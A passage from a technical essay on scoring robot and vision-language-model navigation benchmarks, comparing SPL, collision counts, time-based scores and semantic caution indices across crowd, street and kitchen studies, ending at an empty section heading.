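The problem starts with prediction. A planner that forecasts each person's path separately becomes less certain the further ahead it looks, until the places where people might be cover the whole floor. Better forecasts seem the obvious cure, but Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, present an argument that they are not enough. Let $J(f)$ be the cost of a robot path $f$, and $z_{1:T}$ everything the robot will observe during the run. No planner can have a lower expected cost than

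$$\mathbb{E}_{z_{1:T}}\left[\min_f J(f \mid z_{1:T})\right],$$

which is the cost for a robot that knows everyone's movements before it sets off. In a dense crowd even this cost can be prohibitive, because people walk too close together to leave a gap. Gaps open when people make room for someone coming through, and a planner that ignores this rules out paths that would have become available.

If the robot assumed that everybody would give way, it would stop freezing but become aggressive. The proposed solution is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, with each adjusting to the others.

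In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot completed 488 six-metre runs over about three months. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its runs, compared with 19% for the cooperative planner. According to the researchers, the first planner couldn't find a safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where the robot's movements weren't precise enough to avoid contact. Its excessive caution about the crowd therefore led it to a more dangerous route.

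Another planner headed straight for the goal and repeatedly chose the highest speed that looked safe for the next half second. It was always safe by design, but it slowed sharply as the crowd thickened, and it stopped moving forward above 0.55 people per square metre. The cooperative planner got through denser crowds about as quickly as people steering the robot by remote control.

SPL doesn't count time spent waiting, so this kind of freezing would hardly affect a robot's SPL score, but it would lower its SCT score. The freezing robot problem is therefore a reason to score time, but a much weaker reason to score distance.

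A stopped robot can also confuse people. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, describes one that stopped in the middle of pedestrians' path when continuing would have taken it out of their way. The pedestrians could not tell whether it was yielding, and walked round it on both sides. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants took a robot's stop for hesitation and reported more discomfort. The cooperative cafeteria robot turned on the spot while it looked for a way through, which made its intentions easier to read. Confusion and discomfort matter, though they are usually much less serious than being hit.

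Robots that avoid freezing often collide more. In tests that Trautman and Patel describe, a learned planner called CADRL froze, while another, SARL, kept moving but collided too often to be deployed. The widely used dynamic window approach both froze and collided too often. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, put up to 21 simulated people in a space of 3 by 3 metres. A standard geometric planner stayed safe but often froze. Their own trained robot reached its goal in over 99% of runs, but did so without a collision in only 86%. They warn that large collision penalties can teach a robot to freeze.

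A large penalty for running out of time can have the opposite effect. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot that received 50 points for reaching its goal and lost 50 for either a collision or a timeout. Consider a robot that will run out of time unless it pushes through a crowd. If the chance of a collision is $p$ and it otherwise reaches the goal, pushing through earns $50-100p$ on average, which is better than −50 unless a collision is certain. (The training method softens this by also crediting the robot with an estimate of future reward at a timeout.)

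The trained robot timed out in fewer than 0.5% of runs at every crowd size, but its collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% of runs with five people to 17.4% with ten. Some of this is because the simulated pedestrians walk into a stopped robot. Malmir and colleagues consider a brief stop the safer failure around real people.

### When the world doesn't wait

A robot can also be slow because the model controlling it takes a long time to respond. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) tested eight vision-language models as delivery robots on 36 routes through simulated cities with pedestrians, vehicles, slippery patches and traffic lights. At each decision, the model receives camera images and chooses to move 1, 2 or 4 metres, turn, or wait for up to three seconds. The simulator has one mode that pauses while the model decides and another in which everything around the robot keeps moving.

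The table shows the results in the most crowded setting, where the models made 288 runs in each mode.

| Result | World pauses | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Collisions while deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Decisions per run | 46.4 | 59.7 |
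| Runs ended by a vehicle | 25 | 17 |

The success rate does not reflect the twelvefold rise in collisions, because a robot can bump into a pedestrian and carry on. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was deciding. The models took 19 seconds per decision on average, so the robot stood still for roughly 19 minutes on each route.

Across all three crowd levels, reply time multiplied by the number of decisions explained 93.4% of the variation in collisions across the eight models. Tests in a paused world were a poor guide to collisions in a moving one. Grok 4.6 had the third-fewest collisions when the world paused and the most when it kept moving.

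The rise in collisions probably overstates the danger. The simulator counts a lasting contact repeatedly, so 40 collisions could be far fewer encounters. Its pedestrians follow scripts and can walk into a stationary robot, whereas the people in the airport videos walked around it. Vehicle impacts, the most serious collisions in the test, did not increase. They ended 25 runs in the paused world and 17 in the moving one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

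The instructions also differed between the modes. In the moving world, the prompt included warnings that time was critical and that longer moves increased exposure to obstacles. The share of 4-metre moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2%. Shorter moves require more decisions, and the robot stands in the street during each one, so the wording may have caused some of the extra collisions. Unlike some other robot systems, this one also had no fast controller to move the robot out of the way while the model was generating a decision.

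Roboticists sometimes call a robot passively safe if it is standing still whenever it is in a collision. Most of the collisions in the moving world would meet that standard. But a robot that stops in front of a cyclist who has no time to brake would also meet it, so standing still doesn't always make the robot blameless.

Waiting also failed to protect the robot in this simulation. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to imitate an expert and tested it in the moving world with a fixed 3-second delay per decision. When the model always took the action it rated most likely, it sometimes waited forever at crossings, completing 34% of its runs with 7.2 collisions per run. When it chose actions at random in proportion to its ratings, it got moving again and completed 88% of its runs with 5.3 collisions per run. An agent that stands still can therefore do worse even on a plain collision count,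 at least among pedestrians who don't steer around it.

### How much thinking is too much?

Xu and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before each action. Raising the reasoning setting from the default to the highest tested increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per run, while the success rate barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.8%. The increase came from collisions while the models were deciding, which rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Collisions while acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9.

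The averages hide large differences between models, as these two examples show.

| Model and reasoning setting | Seconds per decision | Collisions while acting | Collisions while deciding | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 3.5 | 24.3 | 13.9 | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 5.2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, highest | 24.2 | 1.8 | 44.7 | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 5.4 | 2.7 | 16.0 | 91.7% |
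| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 12.6 | 5.5 | 27.5 | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, highest | 36.7 | 8.2 | 73.0 | 94.4% |

More reasoning improved Sonnet's actions. Its collisions while acting fell from 24.3 to 1.8 per run, and vehicles ended one of its 36 runs at the highest setting, compared with five at the other two. But it spent much longer standing among pedestrians, so its total collisions were lowest at the default setting. The best amount of deliberation lay between the extremes, as in the psychologists' models of evidence accumulation. Gemini's collisions rose with every increase in reasoning, both while acting and while deciding.

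Whether Sonnet should think longer depends on how much worse it is to be hit by a vehicle than to be bumped by pedestrians. The total number of collisions counts both equally, so it isn't enough to decide this. A robot could also avoid much of the tradeoff by thinking somewhere out of the way.

### Would SPL have picked the safer models?

RT-SAFE also reports SPL, so we can check whether the models with the highest SPL were the safest. The table lists the models in order of SPL. Its figures are for the moving world at default reasoning, averaged over the three crowd levels. Each model made 108 runs.

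| Model | SPL | Collisions per run | Vehicle impacts, all runs | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.967 | 25.6 | 1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.952 | 22.4 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Inkling | 0.943 | 21.9 | 6 | 26.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.933 | 20.9 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.929 | 27.7 | 6 | 11.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.912 | 59.5 | 7 | 40.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.896 | 19.6 | 10 | 4.9 |
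| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.892 | 51.4 | 9 | 40.4 |

SPL was a poor guide to the number of collisions. Sonnet had the fewest collisions but ranked seventh on SPL. The rank correlation between high SPL and few collisions was about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the most crowded setting, the correlation was about −0.2, and Grok had the most collisions of any model but tied for second on SPL.

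SPL tracked vehicle impacts much better. The two models with the highest SPL had the fewest impacts, and the two with the lowest SPL had the most. But plain success rate would have shown this too, because a vehicle impact ends the run and nearly all failures were vehicle impacts. Path length hardly affected the ranking, since every model's successful runs earned at least 97% of full credit.

Reply time multiplied by number of decisions would have been a better guide to the total number of collisions, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the models. A score that weights success by total operating time, including thinking, would probably have ranked models with fewer collisions higher. This is the best evidence here for scoring speed, but it depends on simulated pedestrians who walk into a waiting robot.

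### Is a short path a sign of safety?

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* acknowledges that SPL was not designed as a safety metric, but counts it as one because "deviations from optimal paths often indicate navigation failures with safety implications." Pham and colleagues' results gave this reasoning little support, but a driving system called NovaDrive seems to fit it. *Early Goal-Guided Multi-Scale Fusion for Real-Time Vision–Language Driving* (Patapati and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that NovaDrive had a higher SPL than an earlier system (0.66 versus 0.55) and a lower collision rate (1.2% versus 2.6%).

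A comparison of two systems that differ in many ways can't show that shorter paths and fewer collisions generally go together. The test also used recorded drives, in which other road users can't react to the car. Patapati and Srinivasan attribute the drop in collisions mainly to detailed map information, and the more efficient paths to a training penalty for jerky driving, which suggests that the two improvements had different causes.

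Their tests with parts of the system removed fit this account. Dividing SPL by success rate gives an average path efficiency of 0.79 for the full system, 0.78 without the map, and 0.71 without the penalty for jerky driving. They don't report collision rates for these reduced versions, so it is unclear whether the penalty that shortened the paths also made the car safer.

Shorter paths can go with either fewer or more collisions, depending on how the agents being compared differ. Greater skill usually shortens an agent's path and prevents collisions, while greater caution often prevents collisions by lengthening the path. Shorter paths therefore tend to go with fewer collisions when some agents get lost and others are competent, but the relationship can reverse when all the agents are competent and differ mainly in how much room they leave around obstacles.

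RT-SAFE includes a small test of this. Besides testing the eight large models, Xu and colleagues compared five versions of one small model, in less crowded streets but with the same 3-second delay.

| Version of the small model | Success | SPL | Collisions per 100 metres of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without further training | 25.0% | 0.249 | 17.8 |
| Imitates an expert, always takes its top-rated action | 34.4% | 0.343 | 13.3 |
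| Imitates an expert, chooses in proportion to its ratings | 87.5% | 0.865 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the expert's runs | 78.1% | 0.775 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the expert's runs and its own | 87.5% | 0.870 | 2.0 |

Across all five versions, higher SPL goes with fewer collisions (rank correlation 0.9), but most of that correlation comes from the two versions that usually fail. Among the other three, the imitator that chooses in proportion to its ratings has almost the same SPL as the best version but more than three times as many collisions. It also has a higher SPL than the remaining version, which collides less. Among the eight large models, which nearly always succeed, the correlation is only 0.2. The groups are small and their test settings differ, but we would expect this pattern if SPL distinguishes competent agents from incompetent ones and is a poor measure of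 safety among competent agents.

Yao and colleagues' crowd robots, which differed only in their limit on intrusions, show the reversal: those with longer paths generally had fewer collisions.

A detour can even save time. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that joins streams of pedestrians instead of cutting across them. When the pedestrians replayed recorded walks and could not react to the robot, following the flow led to detours but avoided later conflicts, shortened travel time and made freezing less frequent. SPL would penalize the extra distance, while a time-based score would reward the earlier arrival.

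## Can a benchmark tell well-placed caution from mere slowness?

Collision counts, path lengths and travel times can't show whether a robot was careful in the right places, because each sums up a whole run regardless of what the robot was passing. Bae and colleagues address this problem in OSMA-Bench, a set of 625 kitchen scenarios, by changing only the obstacle between matched runs. They combine five kitchen layouts with seven routes and place 18 obstacles, one at a time, in the same spot on each route. Six obstacles are living (such as a baby or a dog), six are fragile (such as a vase or a glass of water) and six are robust (such as a trash bin or a cushion). They expect the most caution around living things, which can be injured and may move unexpectedly, and the next most around fragile objects, which can break or spill.

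### How the index works

For each run, the researchers measure the smallest gap between the robot and the obstacle. They also measure the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) when it is within 1.25 metres of the obstacle. They divide each of these three by the distance to the obstacle and take the mean and the peak, which brings the total to seven measurements.

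Dividing speed by distance accounts for the same speed being riskier close to an obstacle. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second gets a value of 0.5 at 60 centimetres and 1.0 at 30 centimetres. If it turned straight towards the obstacle, it would arrive in two seconds and one second respectively.

The Semantic Sensitivity Index, or SSI, checks whether these measurements follow the expected order. With three obstacles there are three pairs to compare. If there are no ties, each measurement scores

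$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the expected order}-\text{pairs in the reverse order}}{3}.$$

Suppose a robot passes a baby, a vase and a bin on the same route. The table uses only three of the seven measurements to keep the example short, and its values are invented.

| Measurement | Baby | Vase | Bin | Pairs in expected order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 50 cm | 60 cm | 30 cm | 2 of 3 | +0.33 |
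| Mean speed ÷ distance | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 of 3 | +1.00 |
| Mean jerk ÷ distance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |

The robot leaves more room for the vase than for the baby, so one pair of gaps is in the wrong order. Its speed follows the expected order, but it moves most jerkily near the baby. Its index is the average of the three scores, 0.33. The real index uses all seven measurements, averages over the obstacles within each group, and then averages over the combinations of kitchen and route.

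A robot that ignores what it is passing scores about zero on average at any speed, so slowing down everywhere doesn't raise the index. But the index depends only on the order of the measurements, so gaps of 31, 30 and 29 centimetres get the same maximum score as gaps of 90, 60 and 30. A high index therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot left enough room, which is one reason to read it together with the share of successes that were collision-free.

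### Results by type of robot

Bae and colleagues tested four VLAs and two kinds of system built around VLMs. In one kind, the VLM repeatedly picks the robot's next waypoint from numbered points on an image. In the other, the VLM writes a short program that sets a gap and a speed for each obstacle, and a conventional planner computes the path.

| Type of policy | Success (%) | Successes free of collision (%) | SSI |
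|---|---|---|---|
| VLA (4 models) | 28.1 to 69.2 | 40.6 to 57.8 | −0.595 to −0.262 |
| VLM picks waypoints (8 models) | 47.8 to 96.2 | 77.8 to 89.5 | −0.140 to 0.132 |
| VLM writes code (8 models) | 52.5 to 99.7 | 94.9 to 99.5 | 0.169 to 0.493 |

The VLAs' negative index is weak evidence that they were less cautious around babies than around bins. More likely, they did not distinguish between the obstacles. The index covers only tasks that every model of the same type completed without a collision, which for the VLAs left 6 of the 35 combinations of kitchen and route. Over all their runs, including failures and collisions, their index was between −0.054 and −0.023.

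Explicit instructions didn't help much either. The VLA with the most collision-free successes reached the goal without contact in 38.7% of tasks when its prompt gave only a destination, and in 34.7% when the prompt also named the obstacle and told the robot to slow to half speed and keep a wider distance.

The code-writing systems did best, but they had an easier task because they received an overhead view and a description of the objects in the scene, while the VLAs had only the robot's own cameras. Bae and colleagues therefore compare models only within each type.

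Even the code-writing systems left on average 4 to 11 centimetres less clearance around living obstacles than around fragile ones. This is partly an artefact of the benchmark, because four of the six fragile objects stand on tables, and the planner also avoids the tables, which adds to the measured clearance. In one experiment, clearances followed the expected order in only one of 35 combinations (3%). Leaving out the four objects on tables raised this to 62%. The index therefore probably understates how well these systems adapt their clearance.

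### How the caution got lost

Bae and colleagues examined one of the VLMs, Qwen3.5-9B, to find out why the code-writing systems scored below 0.5. When they asked it only for a suitable gap and speed, its answers followed the expected order almost perfectly, with an index of 0.98. When it had to write the whole program, the index fell to 0.45 for the values in the program and was 0.38 for the robot's movement.

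The programs' instructions to slow down never took effect. In 65% of tasks, the program attached the slow zone to the wrong object. In nearly all the others, the zone was smaller than the distance the program required the robot to keep. For example, a robot that stays 40 centimetres from a baby never enters a slow zone that extends only 30 centimetres.

The researchers then asked for the gap first, then for the speed and the size of the slow zone, and finally for the program, enlarging the zone if it was still too small. This raised the index to 0.58. Average speed divided by distance fell by 53% near living obstacles, 41% near fragile ones and 31% near robust ones. Total travel time would have shown that the robot slowed down, but not that it slowed most near living obstacles, where caution mattered most.

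Its success rate also fell, from 99.5% to 96.5%, and its collision-free success rate fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. All 22 failures involved living obstacles, and in each the model had output a speed of a fifth of normal or less. In 17 of them the robot ran out of time without touching anything. A plain success rate with a time limit can thus penalize slowness near a child. But when the researchers doubled the time allowed for each waypoint, only 6 of the 22 runs succeeded. In most of the others the robot had stalled beside the obstacle, so the time limit was not the main problem.

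### Were the policies that collided less also slower?

Bae and colleagues also report each policy's path length and travel time as multiples of a reference route, which they compute with the obstacle moved out of the way. For all eight VLMs, writing code led to shorter paths, quicker runs and a larger share of collision-free successes than picking waypoints. That difference probably reflects better planning, since both kinds of system used the same models. The VLAs' averages are hard to interpret because they include failed runs, all of which lasted until the 25-second limit.

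A comparison within the code-writing group is more informative. The table lists the six models that succeeded in more than 98% of tasks.

| Model | Success (%) | Collision-free success (%) | Path length | Travel time | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 1.417 | 1.121 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 97.3 | 1.392 | 1.103 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 99.5 | 94.8 | 1.381 | 1.106 | 0.493 |
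| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 99.5 | 94.3 | 1.375 | 1.090 | 0.452 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 98.7 | 94.5 | 1.377 | 1.083 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98.6 | 98.0 | 1.423 | 1.207 | 0.254 |

Among these six, the models with more collision-free successes tended to take longer paths (rank correlation 0.94), take more time (0.77) and have a lower index (−0.71). Qwen3.5-4B is the clearest case of general slowness. It ranks last on plain success and first on collision-free success, with the longest paths, the slowest runs and the lowest index. In a separate single run, its programs specified gaps of 49 centimetres around living obstacles and 43 around robust ones, a much smaller difference than the scenes require.

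Dividing each model's success rate by its path length gives a rough substitute for SPL. RoboBrain ranks first on this score despite having the fewest collision-free successes, and Qwen3.5-4B ranks last despite having the most. The overall ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking by collision-free success. Yet the score correlates fairly well with the index (rank correlation 0.77), perhaps because a robot that detours mainly around babies and dogs makes fewer detours. Six models with such similar results can't establish either pattern, but SPL may favour well-placed caution over uniform caution while still giving too little credit for the collisions that uniform caution prevents.

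The waypoint pickers, which collided more often, showed the opposite pattern. Those with fewer collisions tended to take shorter paths (rank correlation 0.52), as one would expect if these models differ mainly in competence.

The researchers left path length out of the index because, they argue, it mostly reflects which route the robot chose and only indirectly how it behaved beside the obstacle. A policy that detours widely around everything takes long paths whatever the obstacle, which could hide the differences the index is meant to detect. For a similar reason, they excluded kitchens where a central island forces the same detour in every run.

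### Waiting and giving way

OSMA-Bench doesn't test a common form of caution, waiting for someone to move out of the way. Its obstacles never move, even living ones such as a baby, so a robot that waits for one to move will still be waiting when the run ends. Benchmarks with moving people have to decide how to score a robot that gives way.

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, note that the field has no single standard metric comparable to SPL. They list eight principles, including safety, comfort, politeness and proactivity, and argue that how much each matters depends on the situation. For example, a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor should prioritize arriving over politeness. Excessive waiting goes against proactivity, because if every driver at a four-way junction is cautious,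 nobody moves.

People's own ratings of a robot are arguably the best measure, but they are expensive to collect and hard to reproduce. Collision records can mislead. Some robots had good records around the teams that developed them, then bumped into visitors. The developers had probably learned to keep out of the way, so some of the caution behind those good records was theirs.

Organizers of contests usually combine several automatic measures. The iGibson social navigation challenge, as *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes it, averaged success weighted by time with personal-space compliance, the share of time the robot stays far enough from people. Suppose the fastest possible run takes 40 seconds. A robot that waits 10 seconds for someone to pass and never comes too close scores

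$$\frac{0.8+1.0}{2}=0.90.$$

A robot that pushes past without stopping and spends 4 of its 40 seconds in the person's space scores (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. It would have to spend more than 8 seconds there before the patient robot outscored it. The compliance term gives some credit for waiting, but in this example not enough to offset the delay.

The score may not have influenced how the agents were developed, though. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents*, a 2021 paper on that year's winning entry, reports choosing among saved versions of each agent by plain success rate.

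*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) uses a weighted total instead:

$$0.4\times\text{success}+0.3\times\text{SPL}+0.3\times\text{compliance}.$$

None of these terms measures time, so waiting lowers the total only if the robot runs out of time. Detours also lower this total less than they lower SPL. If a careful robot's paths are 20% longer than a hasty robot's, it needs 20% more successes to match the hasty robot's SPL, but only 7.7% more to match the hasty robot's total. It needs even fewer if the detours improve its compliance.

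Compliance is a poor substitute for counting collisions, however. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (2025) reports results for two teams from this contest with nearly equal compliance, 86.4% and 86.1%. The team with the higher compliance hit people in 37.0% of runs, and the other in 34.2%. Compliance measures time spent too close to people, so a brief collision may barely lower it. In this contest a collision also fails the run, so it lowers the total mainly through success and SPL.

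The distance that counts as too close also varies. *SONG* (2026), a simulation platform, sets it at 0.5 metres, while *From Cognition to Precognition* (2024) uses 1 metre because its simulated person and robot have radii of 30 and 25 centimetres. Both report compliance, collisions with people, SPL and time-weighted success separately, so readers can see whether a low efficiency score came with better behaviour around people. *FLUX* (2026) adds the average path length of successful runs, on the grounds that the shortest path among moving people is often unsafe and the ideal path is hard to compute.

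A robot could also score well on compliance by staying in an empty corner. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this by computing its social measures only over successful runs. But a robot that fails whenever a room is crowded is then scored for comfort only in quiet rooms. Readers would have to detect this problem from the success, collision and timeout rates, which the paper reports separately.

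### Strict success in HA-VLN 2.0

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HA-VLN 2.0*, put collisions with people into the definition of success. Their agents follow written directions through 90 scanned buildings with 910 simulated people, who talk on the phone, exercise or climb stairs. HA-VLN's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for the scoring program, defines strict success for one run as

$$S\times\mathbf{1}\left[\max(0,\,n-b)=0\right]$$

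where $S$ is ordinary success, $n$ is the number of collisions with people and $b$ is the number that the benchmark treats as unavoidable. The last factor is 1 if no other collisions occur and 0 otherwise. As with RT-SAFE's share of runs that arrive without a safety event, neither time nor distance affects the result.

The allowance for unavoidable collisions is reasonable if someone blocks the only corridor. But if $b$ is 2, an agent that finds a way to avoid both people scores the same as one that walks into both. Waiting would be an obvious way to avoid them, but the agents have no wait action and can only turn on the spot instead. Most of the simulated people also don't clear the way for long, and only 3.7% of those who move around cover more than 2 metres.

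Adding people and strict success changed the ranking of five agents that hop between fixed viewpoints. These are their success rates in buildings they had not seen in training:

| Agent | Without people, plain success (%) | With people, strict success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rec (PREVALENT) | 63 | 33 |
| Airbert | 62 | 36 |
| Rec (OSCAR) | 59 | 34 |
| NavCoT | 40 | 23 |
| Speaker-Follower | 35 | 21 |

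The leader on plain success fell to third under the strict rule, but only 3 points separate the top three there. The scenes changed along with the metric, so the new order may partly reflect how well each agent copes with people in view. Scoring the same runs under both metrics would separate the metric's effect from that of the scenes.

Collision rates alone would have been a worse guide than strict success, which gives no credit to an agent that avoids people but never arrives. Among agents that move in small steps and had trained without people, the one with the lowest collision rate (0.46) had a strict success rate of only 6%, while BEVBert had a collision rate of 0.56 and a strict success rate of 15%.

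The strict score also depends on how often the simulator checks for contact. With its usual 25-centimetre steps, BEVBert had a strict success rate of 21%. With one-metre steps, the rate was 26% when the simulator checked only at the end of each step, so BEVBert could jump past people without registering a collision. When Dong and colleagues checked every 25 centimetres along these longer steps, the rate fell to 0.4%.

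### When any collision ends the run

*RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) treats all contact as a failure, including contact with furniture and walls. Using an ordinary colour camera, the agent must reach up to 32 goals in a row in an unfamiliar building, each 4 to 8 metres from the last. The first collision ends the run. The benchmark reports how often the agent reaches the first goal, how many goals it reaches on average, and how many collisions it has per kilometre.

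Under this rule, ranking the methods by success gives almost the same order as ranking them by safety. Of the seven methods that Lee and colleagues tested, only two neighbouring pairs swap places in the training buildings. In one pair, NoMaD reached the first goal in 75.8% of runs, with 32.5 collisions per kilometre, and a version that also learned from examples of collisions reached it in 75.0%, with 31.2 collisions per kilometre. Both differences are small, and in the test buildings the version that learned from collisions did better on both measures.

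The close agreement is partly built in, because a collision rules out success, unlike in simulators that let the agent slide along walls.

Chaining the goals also makes the benefit of avoiding collisions easier to detect. In the test buildings, an agent trained with DD-PPO, the method Wijmans and colleagues used for their near-perfect navigator, reached the first goal in 88.6% of runs. A version that also estimated depth from its camera images reached it in 92.8%. But the first agent averaged 13.9 goals per run and the second 20.8, because an agent that collides early loses every later goal. The first agent had 8.7 collisions per kilometre and the second had 3.6.

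Counting collisions per kilometre favours longer paths, which is the opposite of SPL's bias. If two robots collide equally often per goal but one travels 20% further, that robot's collision rate per kilometre is 17% lower, even if the extra distance made it no safer.

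## How can a benchmark reward speed without punishing caution?

Several scoring rules can reward speed and still rank a careful robot above a hasty one. The ranking usually depends on a number the benchmark's designers choose. The table applies the rules to the two robots from the break-even calculation. The hasty robot takes the shortest path, succeeds in 95% of its runs and collides in the other 5%. The careful robot succeeds in 99%, collides in 1% and travels 20% further.

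| Scoring rule | Hasty | Careful | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPL | 0.95 | 0.825 | Hasty |
| Collision-free success, with efficiency as tie-break | 95% | 99% | Careful |
| 10% of extra distance is free | 0.95 | 0.91 | Hasty |
| 25% of extra distance is free | 0.95 | 0.99 | Careful |
| Reference path with safe clearance, 20% longer | 0.95 | 0.99 | Careful |
| At most 5% collisions, then SPL | 0.95 | 0.825 | Hasty |
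| At most 2% collisions, then SPL | Excluded | 0.825 | Careful |
| SPL, minus 1 point per collision | 0.90 | 0.815 | Hasty |
| SPL, minus 5 points per collision | 0.70 | 0.775 | Careful |
| Separate axes | 5% collisions, efficiency 1.00 | 1% collisions, efficiency 0.83 | Neither |

### Collision-free success first

The simplest rule ranks robots by their share of collision-free successes,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,(1-H_i),$$

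where $H_i$ is 1 if the robot collides in run $i$ and 0 otherwise. Time or distance matters only if two robots tie.

Some contests already rank entries by success first, but they leave out the collision term. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which has 100 simulated household activities, ranks entries by the average share of goal conditions met at the end of a run, according to its *Evaluation and Rules*. Simulated time, distance travelled and hand movement break ties, each measured against the average of 200 human demonstrations. The organizers tracked the same three measures in 2025 but did not use them for ranking, according to the winning team's paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). EmbodiedBench, a contest for AI models in simulated homes, ranks teams by success rate and breaks ties by the average number of steps.

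Neither contest lists collisions among its metrics. A robot that knocks over a vase can therefore tie with one that avoids it, and the tie-break favours the quicker robot. *LEASH* (2026) prevents this by sorting runs into harm, safe success and safe but incomplete. A run that causes harm goes in the first category even if the robot finished the task. The main measure is the harm rate, reported with the safe success rate.

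This rule's weakness is that it almost ignores speed. The careful robot would still win, 99% to 95%, even if it took ten times as long. Speed only breaks ties, and exact ties should be rare when scores are averages over many runs.

If a benchmark ranks systems by success first, a small difference in success can outweigh a large one in efficiency. *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (2026) reports tests of a navigation system on 300 routes, with parts of its decision rule removed. Without the efficiency term, the system succeeded 212 times and had an SPL of 0.468. Without the safety term, it succeeded 207 times and had an SPL of 0.572. A success-first benchmark would rank the first version higher because of five more successes, a difference that could easily be chance. The complete system beat both, with 235 successes and an SPL of 0.611, so designers don't always have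 to choose between success and efficiency.

Organizers could treat differences within the margin of error as ties. But then robot A might tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly beats C.

Time limits bring back some pressure for speed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that the BEHAVIOR limit is 1.5 times the average length of the human demonstrations, down from twice that length in 2025. A robot that otherwise works at the average human pace can therefore take up to 50% longer to be careful. The simulation pauses while the robot's software chooses an action, so that time doesn't count toward the limit. The organizers cap it separately, and a run that exceeds the cap scores zero.

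### A free allowance

A tolerance band makes a certain amount of extra distance or time free. If the band is a fraction $b$ of the shortest path, one run earns

$$S\,\min\left(1,\frac{(1+b)L}{P}\right).$$

The BARN Challenge uses this kind of band for time. Of the two robots here, the careful one ranks higher if the band is wider than about 15%.

The formula scores useful and wasted distance the same. With a band of 25%, a robot can wander for a quarter of the path length and get the same score as one that used that distance to avoid a child. The band does limit the waste, unlike a success-first rule. But once most robots stay within the band, it no longer separates them, and organizers may be tempted to narrow it, as BARN's organizers did.

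A percentage is also a poor measure of how much room a precaution needs. A quarter of a 2-metre route is 50 centimetres, which may not be enough to go round a dog. *IndustryNav* (2025), a benchmark set in simulated industrial sites, includes a score that depends on the number of extra steps instead:

$$S\,\max\left(0,\min\left(1,\frac{T^*+100-T}{100}\right)\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the agent took and $T^*$ the number in the reference run. This score falls by one point out of 100 for each extra step on any route, whereas SPL penalizes the same detour more on a short route. As written, the score penalizes even the first extra step, but designers could change it to ignore the first few.

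### A reference path with room to spare

Designers can also change the reference. If $L_c$ is the length of the shortest path that keeps a chosen distance from obstacles, the score becomes

$$S\,\frac{L_c}{\max(P,L_c)}.$$

This works like a tolerance band that is wider on routes where keeping clear of obstacles requires a longer path. On the earlier 10-metre route with a right-angled turn, half a metre of clearance allows the robot a path 7% longer. On a straight, open route it allows no extra distance, so a robot can't use it to wander. However, a robot that scrapes the corner can use the distance it saves to wander elsewhere on the route.

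NAVSIM similarly compares a car's progress with the progress its reference planner could safely have made. The benchmark ignores low progress scores when the planner could safely have covered less than 5 metres (*NAVSIM*, 2024), so a car isn't penalized for waiting where it could hardly have moved anyway.

Xia, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)*, made the opposite choice for robots that may push furniture aside. They compute the shortest path as if all movable objects were absent. If a chair blocks that path, a robot loses credit for going around it. They acknowledge that a perfect score may be impossible.

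The reference path's clearance is hard to choose. A path that keeps half a metre from everything cannot pass through an 80-centimetre doorway, so the clearance has to shrink in narrow places. It should also be larger around a baby than around a bin. Even a well-chosen path does not allow for waiting until someone has passed.

### A cap on risk

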